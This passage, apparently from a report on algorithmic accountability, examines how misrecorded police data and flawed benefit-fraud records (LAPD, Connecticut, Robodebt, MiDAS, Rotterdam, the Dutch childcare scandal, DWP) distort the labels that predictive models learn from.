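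Domestic violence had two codes, one aggravated and one simple, and officers were supposed to say which applied. Between 2008 and 2013, more than three-quarters of reports on domestic violence and child abuse didn't specify the code, and clerks often defaulted to the simple one. Domestic violence cases misfiled this way made up about a fifth of all misfiled assaults. Few people in the process knew the FBI's rules. About 70 percent of the staff the department interviewed after the 2014 story had received little or no training in them.

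The LAPD (2014) had given a similar explanation in its reply to the newspaper. It said the errors affected FBI codes, not the charges suspects faced, and that 1,200 cases were only 1.3 percent of the 94,000 crimes reported that year. The first point is fair, as the conviction in the stabbing case illustrates. The second depends on including many thefts and burglaries in the total, although nobody had accused the department of misfiling those.

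Confusion alone might be expected to produce errors in both directions. In Los Angeles, about 3,700 aggravated assaults a year were recorded as minor offences, and if the department's 6 percent figure held throughout, only about 600 simple assaults a year were recorded as aggravated. A default to the simple code could explain much of this imbalance without any dishonesty. But the department said that its earlier audits had found the same error rate as the newspaper, and it began its large retraining programme only after the story appeared. Pressure to show falling crime may have affected managers' decisions about whether to fix a known error that kept the figures low more than it affected clerks' choice of codes.

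### What a model would learn from the codes

The Inspector General's estimate implies that about 74 percent of reported aggravated assaults had the right code. This is the recording rate d in the record equation, counting only assaults that police knew about. The rate varied by type of assault.

The LAPD generally counted strangulation as aggravated assault only if the victim lost consciousness, and it classified just 20 percent of assaults involving choking as aggravated. Some of the rest were correctly classified as simple assaults, but many were not. A model trained to predict serious assault from these labels would presumably rate choking and domestic violence as less dangerous than other attacks that did similar harm, and places where they are common as safer. Neither the newspaper nor the Inspector General tested this. The PredPol trials in Los Angeles avoided the problem because they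 forecast only burglary and vehicle crime.

Better recording can also mislead a model. The undercount was fairly stable until 2014, so the reported trend was roughly right, but the undercount fell to 18 percent in the first quarter of 2015 as the retraining took effect. Reported aggravated assaults were on course to rise by 27 percent that year, while the Inspector General's adjusted figure was 13 percent. A model trained on data from before and after the change would count the full increase as new violence, although about half of it probably came from better recording. The rest may have been real, since homicides and shootings, which are harder to misfile, also rose by more than a tenth.

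The newspaper's classifier avoided these errors because it compared two fields that different people had filled in for different purposes. The officer described what had happened and a clerk later chose a code, so the clerk's mistake didn't change the description. The method works only if the description is detailed enough, and about 3 percent of the Inspector General's cases had too little detail to classify, such as a report that a victim was "struck" with a "stick".

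### Tickets without a match in court

Connecticut requires police to report the race of drivers they stop, so that researchers can look for racial profiling. In 2018 the state police found that four troopers had invented hundreds of tickets. According to CT Mirror, a local news site, the troopers did this to gain better assignments, pay rises, promotions and special vehicles. The public learned of it only years later, when Hearst Connecticut Media reported it.

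The researchers who maintain the racial-profiling data then checked how widespread the problem was. A genuine ticket should appear in both their database and the records of the court system's infractions bureau, which handles every traffic citation. Their audit, published in June 2023, compared the two sets of records for more than 800,000 infractions that 1,301 troopers had submitted between 2014 and 2021. It found 25,966 entries in the profiling database with no matching court record. Under broader criteria, the number could be as high as 58,553, The Independent reported.

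The comparison also showed that at least 16,000 tickets in the court records were missing from the profiling database, according to the Office of Governor Ned Lamont in *Governor Lamont Commissions Independent Review of Falsified Reporting of Traffic Records* (2023). The office put the surplus entries at 3.2 percent of records and the missing ones at 2.4 percent.

Surplus entries were more likely to be for white drivers, and missing entries were more likely to be for Black or Hispanic drivers. Both errors made the share of tickets going to minority drivers look smaller than it was.

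In a hypothetical example, troopers write 1,000 real tickets, 300 to Black or Hispanic drivers and 700 to white drivers. They add 32 false entries, 28 of them for white drivers, and fail to report 24 real tickets, 12 of them to white drivers. The database then has 1,008 entries, 292 of them for Black or Hispanic drivers, whose share falls from 30 to 29 percent. The shift is small across a whole force, and it would conceal a disparity rather than create one. Even with the flawed data, the state's periodic reports had found that police stopped Black and Hispanic drivers disproportionately.

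The distortion can be much larger for an individual trooper. If a trooper writes 100 real tickets, 30 of them to minority drivers, and then invents 50 for white drivers, the share recorded for minority drivers falls from 30 percent to 20 percent. A model trained on the database to spot biased troopers would probably rate this trooper as less biased because of the invented tickets. A model of productivity would also give the trooper a higher score. Both are inferences, since the audit examined the records and did not train any model on them.

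### How many entries were deliberate

Governor Lamont commissioned an independent investigation led by Deirdre Daly, a former federal prosecutor. Her report, released in February 2024, covered 81 active troopers and constables the audit had identified. Daly concluded that 74 had probably not committed intentional misconduct and referred the other seven to internal affairs. She attributed most discrepancies to "inattention and carelessness", including dispatchers' mistakes and faults in ticket printers and patrol-car computers. She found no evidence that anyone had set out to skew the racial data. Newsday (2024) reported Lamont as saying that a lot of any overreporting by the seven officers was meant "to enhance the look of productivity".

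The police union felt vindicated and called the audit rushed and sloppy. Ken Barone, one of the auditors, replied that the new report largely confirmed his team's findings and explained some of the inaccurate records. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "falsified", which the auditors used for unmatched entries to mean that they did not reflect a real stop. Many readers would take it to mean that someone had lied, but the auditors had not investigated whether anyone had.

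Unlike the audit, which counted records, Daly's investigation judged individual officers. Her figures also covered only officers still in service, relied on the state police's own reconciliation of the data, and left open whether anyone had deliberately failed to report stops. The ACLU of Connecticut (2024), a civil liberties group, said that reading her report carefully had reinforced its concerns. By June 2024, investigators had looked at 16 officers, including nine added by the force's internal review, according to Connecticut DESPP's *Commissioner Higgins Provides Update on Investigation Into Racial Profiling Data* (2024). Federal investigators closed their criminal inquiry that August, although seven officers could still face internal discipline, according to Governing's *Feds Close Investigation into Connecticut's Fake Traffic Tickets*.

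The audit's count is the more useful figure for a developer because intent, though very important for discipline, hardly matters for training data. The count is still imperfect, because a real warning that a dispatcher entered as a ticket would have no match in court, even though the driver's recorded race could be correct.

Comparing records can also expose false reports by a single officer. A Hartford police officer told his superiors that he had made 575 traffic stops in a year, but the department's records system showed 380. Investigators found that he had also filed forms for 33 stops that never happened, and those forms went to the state for its racial analysis of traffic stops, according to iNFOnews' *Connecticut officer submitted fake reports on traffic stops that never happened*.

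### When software drafts the report

These checks worked because someone had made a second, independent record. Such records may become less common as police departments adopt AI to draft reports, a practice Watford described. These tools can use the audio from an officer's body camera to write a description of the incident for the officer to edit and approve.

Small changes in wording could affect how a crime is classified. In the Los Angeles review, a statement that the victim could not breathe helped to make a strangulation an aggravated assault, whereas the word "choked" alone did not. A language model that shortened "could not breathe" to "choked" would remove the detail that the classification depends on. The draft might also omit an injury that the officer saw but nobody mentioned aloud. To trace an omission to the software or to the officer's editing, an auditor would need the recording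 and the first draft as well as the approved report.

The Times's method would also be much less effective if the same software wrote the description and suggested the crime code. A misunderstanding in one would tend to appear in the other, so a classifier looking for conflicts between them would find none. Later models trained on these reports would learn the first model's omissions as well as the officers'.

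## Benefit debts calculated from averaged income

Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. They matter for machine learning because they created debt and fraud records in bulk, and agencies use such records as labels when training fraud-detection models. One faulty calculation in either system could produce thousands of wrong records, whereas staff in Los Angeles and Connecticut made wrong entries case by case.

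Benefit agencies usually assess claimants by the week or fortnight, whereas tax and wage records may cover a quarter or a year. To compare the two, both systems divided the income for the longer period evenly among the shorter ones. Someone who worked for half the year and then lost the job would appear to have worked all year at half the pay.

### How averaging creates a debt

Suppose a woman in Australia earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, A$26,000 in total. She then loses her job, spends the remaining 13 fortnights on benefits and correctly reports zero income for each. Averaging divides A$26,000 by 26 and assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight. The annual total is still right, but half of it is assigned to fortnights when she earned nothing.

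The size of the resulting debt depends on the benefit rules. Under a simplified, hypothetical rule, the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight. The first A$100 of earnings does not affect it, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents.

| Per fortnight | While working | While on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | none claimed | A$500 |
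| Benefit due on averaged income | none claimed | A$50 |
| Apparent overpayment | none | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment comes to A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

Averaging can also create a debt for someone who is on benefit all year. If the same woman earned A$2,000 one fortnight and nothing the next, she would be entitled to A$6,500 over the year, but only A$1,300 on averaged income. The difference arises because a benefit cannot fall below zero. Under this rule, it reaches zero at A$1,100 of earnings, so the last A$900 she earns in a working fortnight does not reduce it further. Averaging moves that money into a fortnight when she earned nothing, where most of it reduces her benefit.

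### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services ran the scheme from about July 2015 to November 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, concluded that averaging as the scheme used it was neither accurate nor lawful. The overview of its report, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), describes the process:

1. The department obtained tax office data on what employers had paid each benefit recipient.
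2. Software compared this income with what the recipient had declared.
3. If the figures differed, the department told the recipient to go online and explain.
4. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the software averaged the income over the period of employment that the employer had given. This was often the whole tax year.
5. If the averaged income was high enough to reduce the benefit in any fortnight, the department raised a debt, often with a 10 percent penalty. It could recover the money from current benefits or tax refunds, or send debt collectors.

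The department was already matching the data before Robodebt. Each year it selected about 20,000 discrepancies that were most likely to involve an overpayment. For each one, an officer reviewed the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for detailed pay records. The first round of Robodebt covered 866,857 possible overpayments, and recipients had to disprove the debt themselves.

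This could be very hard. Some recipients needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had advised keeping them for six months. Letters went to old addresses, and the department left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people towards the website. Some recipients logged in and confirmed a correct annual total without being warned that the department would average it and charge them with a debt.

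In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of recipients made contact. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces the commission's conclusion that the department should have expected 60 percent of its reviews to produce probably inaccurate debts. The actual share was higher, with 76 percent of people in the online scheme, or 99,404 recipients, having debts based on averaging by late January 2017.

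The Royal Commission described the scheme as treating people as though they had received income when they had not, with the "further fiction that they now owed something back". Officials defended averaging as the best available evidence when a recipient had not supplied any. But failure to answer a letter is not evidence of when someone earned money, and the department had legal powers to ask employers. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit policy, had warned in late 2014 that the law required actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few months later did not mention averaging.

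### How many recipients had steady earnings

Averaging would do little harm if most recipients earned about the same every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, tested this for the commission with government data on people who received the main working-age and student payments between 2010 and 2019. He summarised the results on Austaxpolicy, a tax policy site.

Among recipients who had income, fewer than 3 percent of those on youth payments had stable income over the tax year. The share was around 5 percent for those on the main unemployment and adult student payments, and between 5 and 10 percent for those on parenting payments. More than 90 percent of people with variable income had periods when it differed from their average by over A$100 a fortnight, and more than 80 percent had periods when it differed by over A$200.

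Many people also receive benefits for only part of a year. Deanna Amato had worked full-time for the first half of the tax year and then claimed a student payment, almost exactly like the woman in the worked example. Her 2019 test case led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful.

Whiteford's evidence shows that the assumption behind averaging was false for nearly everyone with earnings. Some averaged debts may still have been real, because people with irregular income may also have under-reported it.

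### Refunds, settlements and findings of corruption

According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It has since refunded the money and cancelled the debts.

These totals count debts that had no lawful basis, whether or not the amounts were correct. The settlement has a separate category for people whose debt, when officials recalculated it by another method, was at least as large as the sum the government had taken. Some recipients had therefore probably been overpaid, but there was no way to tell which ones from the averaged debts.

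The court first approved a settlement of about A$112 million in 2021. The Royal Commission later uncovered documents supporting a more serious claim that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026 the court approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation. This settlement also covers people who suffered psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death. About 125,000 people had registered claims, and the total cost to the government has passed A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). Fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and individually assessed payments are expected to start in mid-2028, according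 to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found serious corrupt conduct by two officials and none by the other four. One official had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while the two departments prepared the Cabinet proposal. The other had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent watchdog that investigated the scheme and concluded in April 2017 that the system complied with the law. Averaging continued for another two and a half years.

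### Income apportionment

Australia also had an older problem, income apportionment, that is easy to confuse with Robodebt. Until December 2020, recipients had to report what they earned within each benefit fortnight, even if their employer's pay periods began and ended on different days. When officials reviewed a case and could not tell which days a payslip covered, they divided the pay evenly across two or more benefit fortnights. Apportionment usually relied on payslips or similar records and spread income over weeks, whereas Robodebt relied on tax data and often spread it over a year.

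*Miscalculation*, Klapdor's 2025 briefing for Australia's Parliamentary Library, gives the example of a casual worker whose two benefit fortnights overlap with three pay periods. The worker's reported earnings entitle them to A$526.50 in benefit over the four weeks. Apportioning the earnings reduces this to A$463.80, so a review would find an overpayment of A$62.70.

The error is small in this case, but the practice went back more than 30 years. The Department of Social Services estimates that it could affect 5.3 million debts, worth A$4.3 billion and held by 2.9 million people. Officials could recalculate only a small proportion of the cases they sampled. Most of the recalculated debts fell, and a few people were owed money. Klapdor adds that many Robodebt-era debts based on payslips or bank statements probably involved apportionment too. A recalculated Robodebt is therefore not always a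 reliable correction.

The government cancelled the averaged debts, but Parliament passed a law that retroactively made the apportioned ones valid. The law changed the legal status of these records without establishing which days anyone had worked. Services Australia's *Information about income apportionment* explains that affected people can apply for a payment of up to A$600, and that the agency began restarting paused debt collection in June 2026.

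### MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. It searched past claims for signs of fraud and issued most of its findings without human review. The agency had not released details of the algorithm when Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* examined the system, so the account of its rules comes largely from lawsuits and claimants' lawyers.

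One rule spread income evenly over a calendar quarter. Kevin Grifka earned US$9,407.13 in early 2015 before his employer laid him off at the start of February. The agency divided this sum by the 13 weeks of the quarter and accused him of earning US$723.62 every week, including the weeks when he was unemployed.

Another rule applied when a claimant and an employer disagreed. Carmelita Colvin's employer reported that she had quit, which would have made her ineligible, while Colvin understood that she had lost her job. According to her lawyer, the software automatically treated the employer's account as correct, and the state demanded more than US$13,000 from her. At a hearing years later, the employer admitted that she had relied on second-hand accounts from two other workers. A judge dismissed the case in early 2020, but by then Colvin had lost a job with a county sheriff's office because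 of the fraud charge.

Claimants formally had a chance to respond. MiDAS sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to an online account that people had little reason to check once their benefits had ended. They had ten days to answer. According to a summary of *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* by midpage, a legal research site, the questions did not explain the facts behind the suspicion. Claimants who did not respond, or who gave any affirmative answer, were automatically found to have committed fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, on top of repayment.

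When people did not reply, Robodebt recorded a debt and MiDAS recorded a finding of intentional fraud, although neither a missing reply nor averaged wages are evidence of intent.

In *Cahoo*, claimants sued the officials who had run the system. A federal appeals court ruled in January 2019 that their due process claim could proceed, because the right to notice and a hearing before the state takes someone's property was already clearly established, and the use of new technology did not excuse the officials. The court rejected their equal protection and unreasonable seizure claims. At this early stage it had to read the facts in the claimants' favour, so the ruling did not establish how MiDAS worked. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* reports that a separate case in the state courts, *Bauserman*, ended in January 2024 with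 a US$20 million settlement for about 3,000 people.

### What the error rates count

Published error rates for MiDAS differ because they cover different sets of cases. Undark attributes the best-known figure, 93 percent, to the agency's partial audit. Charette, in *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System*, gives the results of a fuller review of cases from October 2013 to September 2015.

| Cases reviewed | Number | Wrong fraud findings |
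|---|---|---|
| Automated cases in the partial audit | about 22,000 | 93% |
| All fully automated cases | 40,195 | 85% |
| Cases with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The 93 and 85 percent error rates are compatible. If the partial audit covered a subset of the 40,195 cases, about three-quarters of the remaining findings must have been wrong. Carr gives 93 percent as the error rate of the whole system, but 85 percent, or about 34,000 false findings, is the better figure. Human involvement was associated with far fewer errors, though staff may have handled different kinds of cases.

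A claimant wrongly found to have committed fraud may still have been overpaid. A law professor told Undark that most overpayments result from a mistake the worker or employer made on a form, which is not fraud.

Success rates on appeal would be a poor substitute for these reviews, because they cover only people who appealed. Brian Russell, an electrician, learned of the charge against him when the state took US$11,000 from his tax refund. When he finally reached someone at the agency, they told him he had missed the 30-day deadline to appeal. The finding against him would have stood if a university law clinic had not taken his case.

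### A thought experiment

Rotterdam later trained a fraud model on past investigations. Another agency could do the same with files like those from Robodebt or MiDAS, and treat every unappealed finding as confirmed.

Suppose 1,000 people have steady jobs and 1,000 have irregular work, and 50 people in each group have under-reported their income. Averaging identifies all 100 of them and produces no false debts for steady workers, but it produces false debts for 380 of the 950 honest irregular workers. The recorded rate is then 5 percent for steady workers and 43 percent for irregular workers. In the record equation, the true rate p and the recording rate d are the same for both groups, and only the false-entry rate f differs.

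A model trained on these labels would rate irregular workers as almost nine times as risky. It would give high scores to people who had gaps between jobs, worked for several employers or returned to study in the middle of the tax year. If many of the findings resulted from non-response, an out-of-date address might also raise the score. But only 50 of the 430 irregular workers with a recorded debt had under-reported anything.

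In effect, the agency would have a detector of irregular work. Removing findings that a later review overturned would help if the review had covered every case and the files recorded the results. Removing only the legally invalid debts would leave Australia's apportioned debts in the training data.

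## Rotterdam: a fraud model trained on past investigations

Robodebt and MiDAS applied fixed rules, but the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model trained on the city's own case files. Rotterdam built the model with the consulting firm Accenture and used it from 2017 to 2021 to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients for risk of fraud.

Outsiders know a lot about this model because the city gave its code, internal evaluations and eventually the trained model to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom. *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) explains that the newsroom's reporters filed more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam was willing to share its code.

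### How the model produced a score

The model used 315 variables about each recipient, from age and neighbourhood to the number of emails the person had sent the city, to produce a score between 0 and 1. The city ranked everyone by score and referred the top tenth for investigation. That would be about 3,000 people, but the city typically investigated 1,000 to 1,500 of them a year. Some of those investigated had to show bank statements or proof of address. Others received home visits, in which investigators reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Even small errors could lead to a cut in benefits or a large repayment demand.

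The model was a gradient boosting machine, which adds up the results of many small decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of questions, such as whether the recipient is a woman. Each tree in Rotterdam's model had up to nine questions, and the answers led to an end point with a number attached. One tree of this size predicts poorly, so training builds up the score in steps. In simplified form:

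1. Give everyone the same rough score and measure how far it is from each person's label, which is 1 for fraud and 0 for no fraud.
2. Build a tree that predicts these errors from the variables.
3. Add part of the tree's prediction to the scores, which brings them slightly closer to the labels.
4. Measure the remaining errors and build the next tree.

Rotterdam's model had 500 such trees.

### What counted as fraud

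The training data consisted of people the city had already investigated, each labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". The "yes fraud" label covered both deliberate and accidental breaches. Recipients must report changes in their finances and living situation, so someone who forgot to mention a new flatmate could get the same label as someone who concealed a job.

The city described the model's purpose as broader than detecting fraud. In answers to parliamentary questions, published by the lower house of the Dutch parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2021), the government passed on the city's explanation that the model estimated the chance that there was a problem with a benefit's lawfulness. Rotterdam also told Lighthouse Reports that it wanted to find unreported changes quickly, before recipients built up large debts.

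Predicting paperwork errors is reasonable and could help people if it led to a friendly phone call, but in Rotterdam it could lead to a fraud investigation. A model trained on this label cannot distinguish people who are likely to cheat from people who are likely to make mistakes. Recipients with weak Dutch or an unstable household probably find the reporting rules harder to follow, so they could get high scores without being any less honest.

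### How people got into the training data

Rotterdam said that until 2021 it chose welfare recipients to interview in three ways: by random sample, through themed investigations and with the model itself. It used the results of all three as training data. Lighthouse Reports also lists anonymous tips as a source, and says a themed investigation might cover all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood.

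About half the people in the training data had a fraud label, compared with about 21 percent of those the city had investigated at random. The city used the model's scores only to rank people. If selection had inflated the odds of a fraud label equally for every group, the scores would have been too high but the ranking would have been the same. But tips and themed investigations are unlikely to reach every group equally.

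The training set included only 52 people under 27. This age group made up 6.93 percent of the city's welfare recipients, so a representative set of the same size would have included about 880. Yet age was the most important variable in the city's own evaluation, nearly three times as important as the next. When the reporters changed only people's ages, the average score ranged from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher.

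With 52 cases, changing one label shifts the group's fraud rate by about two percentage points, and a single themed investigation could have supplied many of the cases. The shortage of data matters less for older recipients. Scores fell with age throughout the range, and the difference between 40-year-olds and 60-year-olds, for example, was presumably based on far more data.

### A false link between sex and fraud

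Lighthouse Reports uses the example of anonymous tips to explain how mixing cases selected in different ways can mislead a model. In this hypothetical example, 20 percent of women and 20 percent of men on welfare have broken a rule. Random checks find a breach 20 percent of the time, while tips are right 60 percent of the time. Neighbours report women more often than men, so 600 of the 1,000 women in the training data came from tips, but only 200 of the 1,000 men.

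| How the city chose them | Women checked | Breaches found | Men checked | Breaches found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous tip | 600 | 360 | 200 | 120 |
| Random sample | 400 | 80 | 800 | 160 |
| Total | 1,000 | 440 (44%) | 1,000 | 280 (28%) |

A model trained on the totals would rate women as about 1.6 times as risky as men, although their true fraud rates are equal. Every label in the table is correct, but combining the two methods without recording which one produced each case makes the accuracy of the tips look like a difference between women and men. The pedestrian searches Rambachan and Roth studied had a similar problem, but there the group facing prejudice looked safer because officers had searched its members indiscriminately.

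If the city had recorded how it chose each person, a developer could compare women and men chosen by the same method and find no difference. Training on the random sample alone would also remove the false link, but would discard 800 of the 2,000 cases. Lighthouse Reports considers this kind of distortion very likely in Rotterdam, but does not know which groups it affected.

The model's own picks could then create a feedback loop, though not quite like the one in patrol data, because an investigation leaves a record even when it finds nothing. If the model picked another 1,000 women only because they were women, and investigators found breaches in 200 cases, the rate for women in the training data would fall from 44 to 32 percent, weakening the false link. The link could persist if investigators looked harder at people with high scores, since a home visit probably uncovers more small breaches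 than a check of bank statements.

### Opinions and codes as inputs

The 315 inputs were administrative records too, and some of them were caseworkers' opinions. Caseworkers could comment on a recipient's appearance, self-esteem or ability to persuade others. A caseworker may have noted low self-esteem to arrange help, but the same note could raise the recipient's fraud score.

Empty fields also affected scores. People with weak Dutch were less likely to have a comment in fields such as "attitude", perhaps because their caseworkers found it harder to talk with them. The missing comments slightly raised the score of one profile the reporters tested, a young migrant worker.

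About 20 variables concerned language. One was a code for which of 265 languages a person spoke. Many recipients had the code 0, and the city admitted it did not understand what this meant. People with that code were over-represented among the high scores, while speakers of Dutch and Turkish were under-represented. An algorithm can use a code like this whenever it correlates with the label, even if nobody knows what the code stands for.

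*Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) argues that the city could have recognised the danger from the list of variables alone. Several variables concerned motherhood, household composition and past partners. The paper traces these to a long history of welfare policy that treated the male-breadwinner family as normal and single mothers, especially migrants, as suspect.

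Reading the list of variables is easy and requires no access to the model, but it doesn't show how much each variable matters. For example, whether a recipient was single had little effect on the score, but the length of their current or most recent relationship did affect it.

### What the reporters tested

Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy. It sent charts of each variable instead, and the reporters found that the file behind the charts contained real rows of data, without names or postcodes. The city confirmed that this was a mistake. Lighthouse Reports decided to use the data for its analysis and delete them after publication.

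The reporters tested every variable in two ways. The simple comparison counted, for instance, how many women and how many men in the real data scored in the top tenth. A difference could arise because the women were younger or more often had children. For the controlled comparison, the reporters made two copies of the data, set everyone's sex to male in one and female in the other, and scored both. Any difference between a person's two scores then came from sex alone.

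| Comparison | Method | Chance of a top-tenth score |
|---|---|---|
| Poor Dutch and good Dutch | Controlled | about 2.2 times as high |
| Women and men | Controlled | 1.25 times as high |
| People with and without financial problems | Simple | more than twice as high |
| Mothers with financial problems and men with the opposite traits | Controlled | almost three times as high |
| Migrant mothers and single Dutch men | Controlled | more than five times as high |

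The two methods sometimes gave different results. Among the real people, parents were almost 1.7 times as common in the highest-scoring tenth as in the data as a whole. When the reporters gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the factor was only 1.09, so most of the excess came from other traits that parents tend to share, such as having been in a relationship. By contrast, women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's among the real people but almost 0.02 higher when the reporters changed only sex, so other differences between women and men had hidden part of the effect of sex.

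Some of the altered people were implausible, such as a person over 60 with a young child. The reporters also tested the model on its own training data, which could have skewed the results, so they repeated the tests on artificial data with similar statistical patterns and mostly got similar results. The top-tenth threshold also came from the training data, where scores were higher than among recipients generally. About 26 percent of people in the migrant-mother copy scored above that threshold, and nearly half scored above an estimate of the one the city would have used in practice.

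### What the missing labels left open

These tests show how the model responded to people's traits, but not whether the higher scores were justified, because the city did not supply the fraud labels. With the labels, the reporters could have checked whether women and men with the same score were recorded as having committed fraud equally often, and which group had more false alarms. Even then, they would have been comparing the scores with the results of past investigations, which may have focused too heavily on some groups. The best test would have used only people the city had selected at random for investigation, but the reporters did not know who they were.

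The legal objection to using language is independent of these results. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which advises the government, considers it indirect discrimination on the basis of origin to select people as high-risk because of their language.

The city's evaluation found the model 50 percent more accurate than random selection. If this refers to the share of investigations that find a breach, that share would rise from 21 percent under random selection to about 32 percent, and about 68 of every 100 people the model picked would have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who examined the model's performance curve for Lighthouse Reports, called it "essentially random guessing". The city's figure suggests that the model was somewhat better than that, but the gain is small for such an intrusive system.

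### The city's response

Rotterdam accepted the findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had changed the selection of variables four times before putting the model on hold in mid-2021, and concluded that the model could never be entirely free of bias or the appearance of bias. The city also came to see the language variables as an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, although it noted that some Dutch-born residents also have low literacy.

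The city's code already included a script to check whether people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among the high scores, but the city confirmed that it had not used it. In 2021 the municipal audit office had also warned that using fluency in Dutch as a variable could cause discrimination. The city's executive accepted all the recommendations in the office's report, according to Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie* (2021). According to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2*, a second report on the city's algorithms was considerably milder.

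Changing the variables could not have fixed the whole problem if part of it came from how Rotterdam had chosen and labelled the training cases. Amsterdam later took a different approach, giving some training cases more influence than others.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A fraud label in Rotterdam at least followed an investigation. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, and officials at one point recorded "intent or gross negligence" based on the amount owed. The term was supposed to mean knowing wrongdoing or negligence bordering on it. Parents with this mark could not get a payment plan based on what they could afford and had to repay the full debt within 24 months. *Onderzoeksrapport Grensbedragen O/GS en MSNP* (2021), by the central government's audit service, Auditdienst Rijk, confirmed that from 10 to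 22 February 2016 the authority applied the mark without further checks to childcare debts above €3,000 a year and to other benefit debts totalling €5,000 or more. About 990 people received the mark in that period, and officials had not assessed the conduct of about 920 of them.

Two ministers conceded in a letter to parliament, Belastingdienst's *Onderzoeksrapport ADR* (2021), that the only aim was to keep workloads manageable. Debts themselves were ordinary, as about a third of recipients had to repay some or all of their benefits, according to *Werkinstructie bepalen Opzet of Grove Schuld (OGS) (TG304)* (2017), a staff instruction from Belastingdienst/Toeslagen, the authority's benefits office. Individual assessment was not always much better. Another of the office's instructions directed staff to assume that no childcare had taken place, and that there was therefore intent or gross negligence,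 if a parent had not answered requests for information. As with MiDAS, a failure to respond was treated as evidence of wrongdoing. A model trained on the marks from February 2016 would mostly learn to recognise large debts.

### Universal Credit in the UK

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has published more than Rotterdam has about the outcomes of its model's referrals. The model scores requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, and refers the riskiest to an official who decides whether to pay. Its label comes from the outcomes of past requests, according to DWP's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. DWP withheld the details of the training data from the record.

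Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that an internal analysis from February 2024 found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a later assessment for the year to March 2025, compared how often the model referred people in different groups with how often officials then refused to pay. A value of 1 means no difference from the comparison group.

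| Group | Compared with | Chance of referral | Chance of refusal after referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The clearest sign of a fault is in the 55-to-65 group. The model referred them almost three times as often, but officials refused a much smaller share of those referrals. The result for foreign nationals is harder to interpret. Similar refusal rates could mean that fraud was more common among their requests, or that officials were more willing to refuse them. DWP counts a referral as correct when an official refuses payment, so its figures cannot show which explanation is right. IMA (2026), a citizens' rights watchdog, received assurances that nationality is not a risk factor in the model,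 but other inputs may be associated with nationality. DWP saw minimal concern about discrimination and kept using the model, but promised to retrain it.

DWP has some protection against the problem in Rotterdam's data. It mixes randomly chosen requests with the high-risk ones and does not tell officials which are which. It reports finding fraud about three times as often in the requests the model flags as in the random ones. However, in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, Schofield (2025), the department's most senior civil servant, told MPs that it had no formal programme of random enquiries to measure fraud in advances. He put the model's direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests.

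In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year, how many of those referrals officials had upheld, and how the results differed between groups. The department gave no figures and replied that it does not use AI to "refer claims directly for fraud investigation", according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). This may be literally correct, since the advances model sends requests to officials who make payment decisions. But the department's fairness assessment describes the requests those officials refuse as confirmed fraud.

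In November, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing another model, which selects existing Universal Credit claims for review. Staff will make all the decisions. If the department later trains models on the results of these reviews, it will need to record how it selected each claim and include some claims chosen at random, or it may repeat Rotterdam's mistake.

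## Amsterdam: an attempt to remove the bias by reweighting

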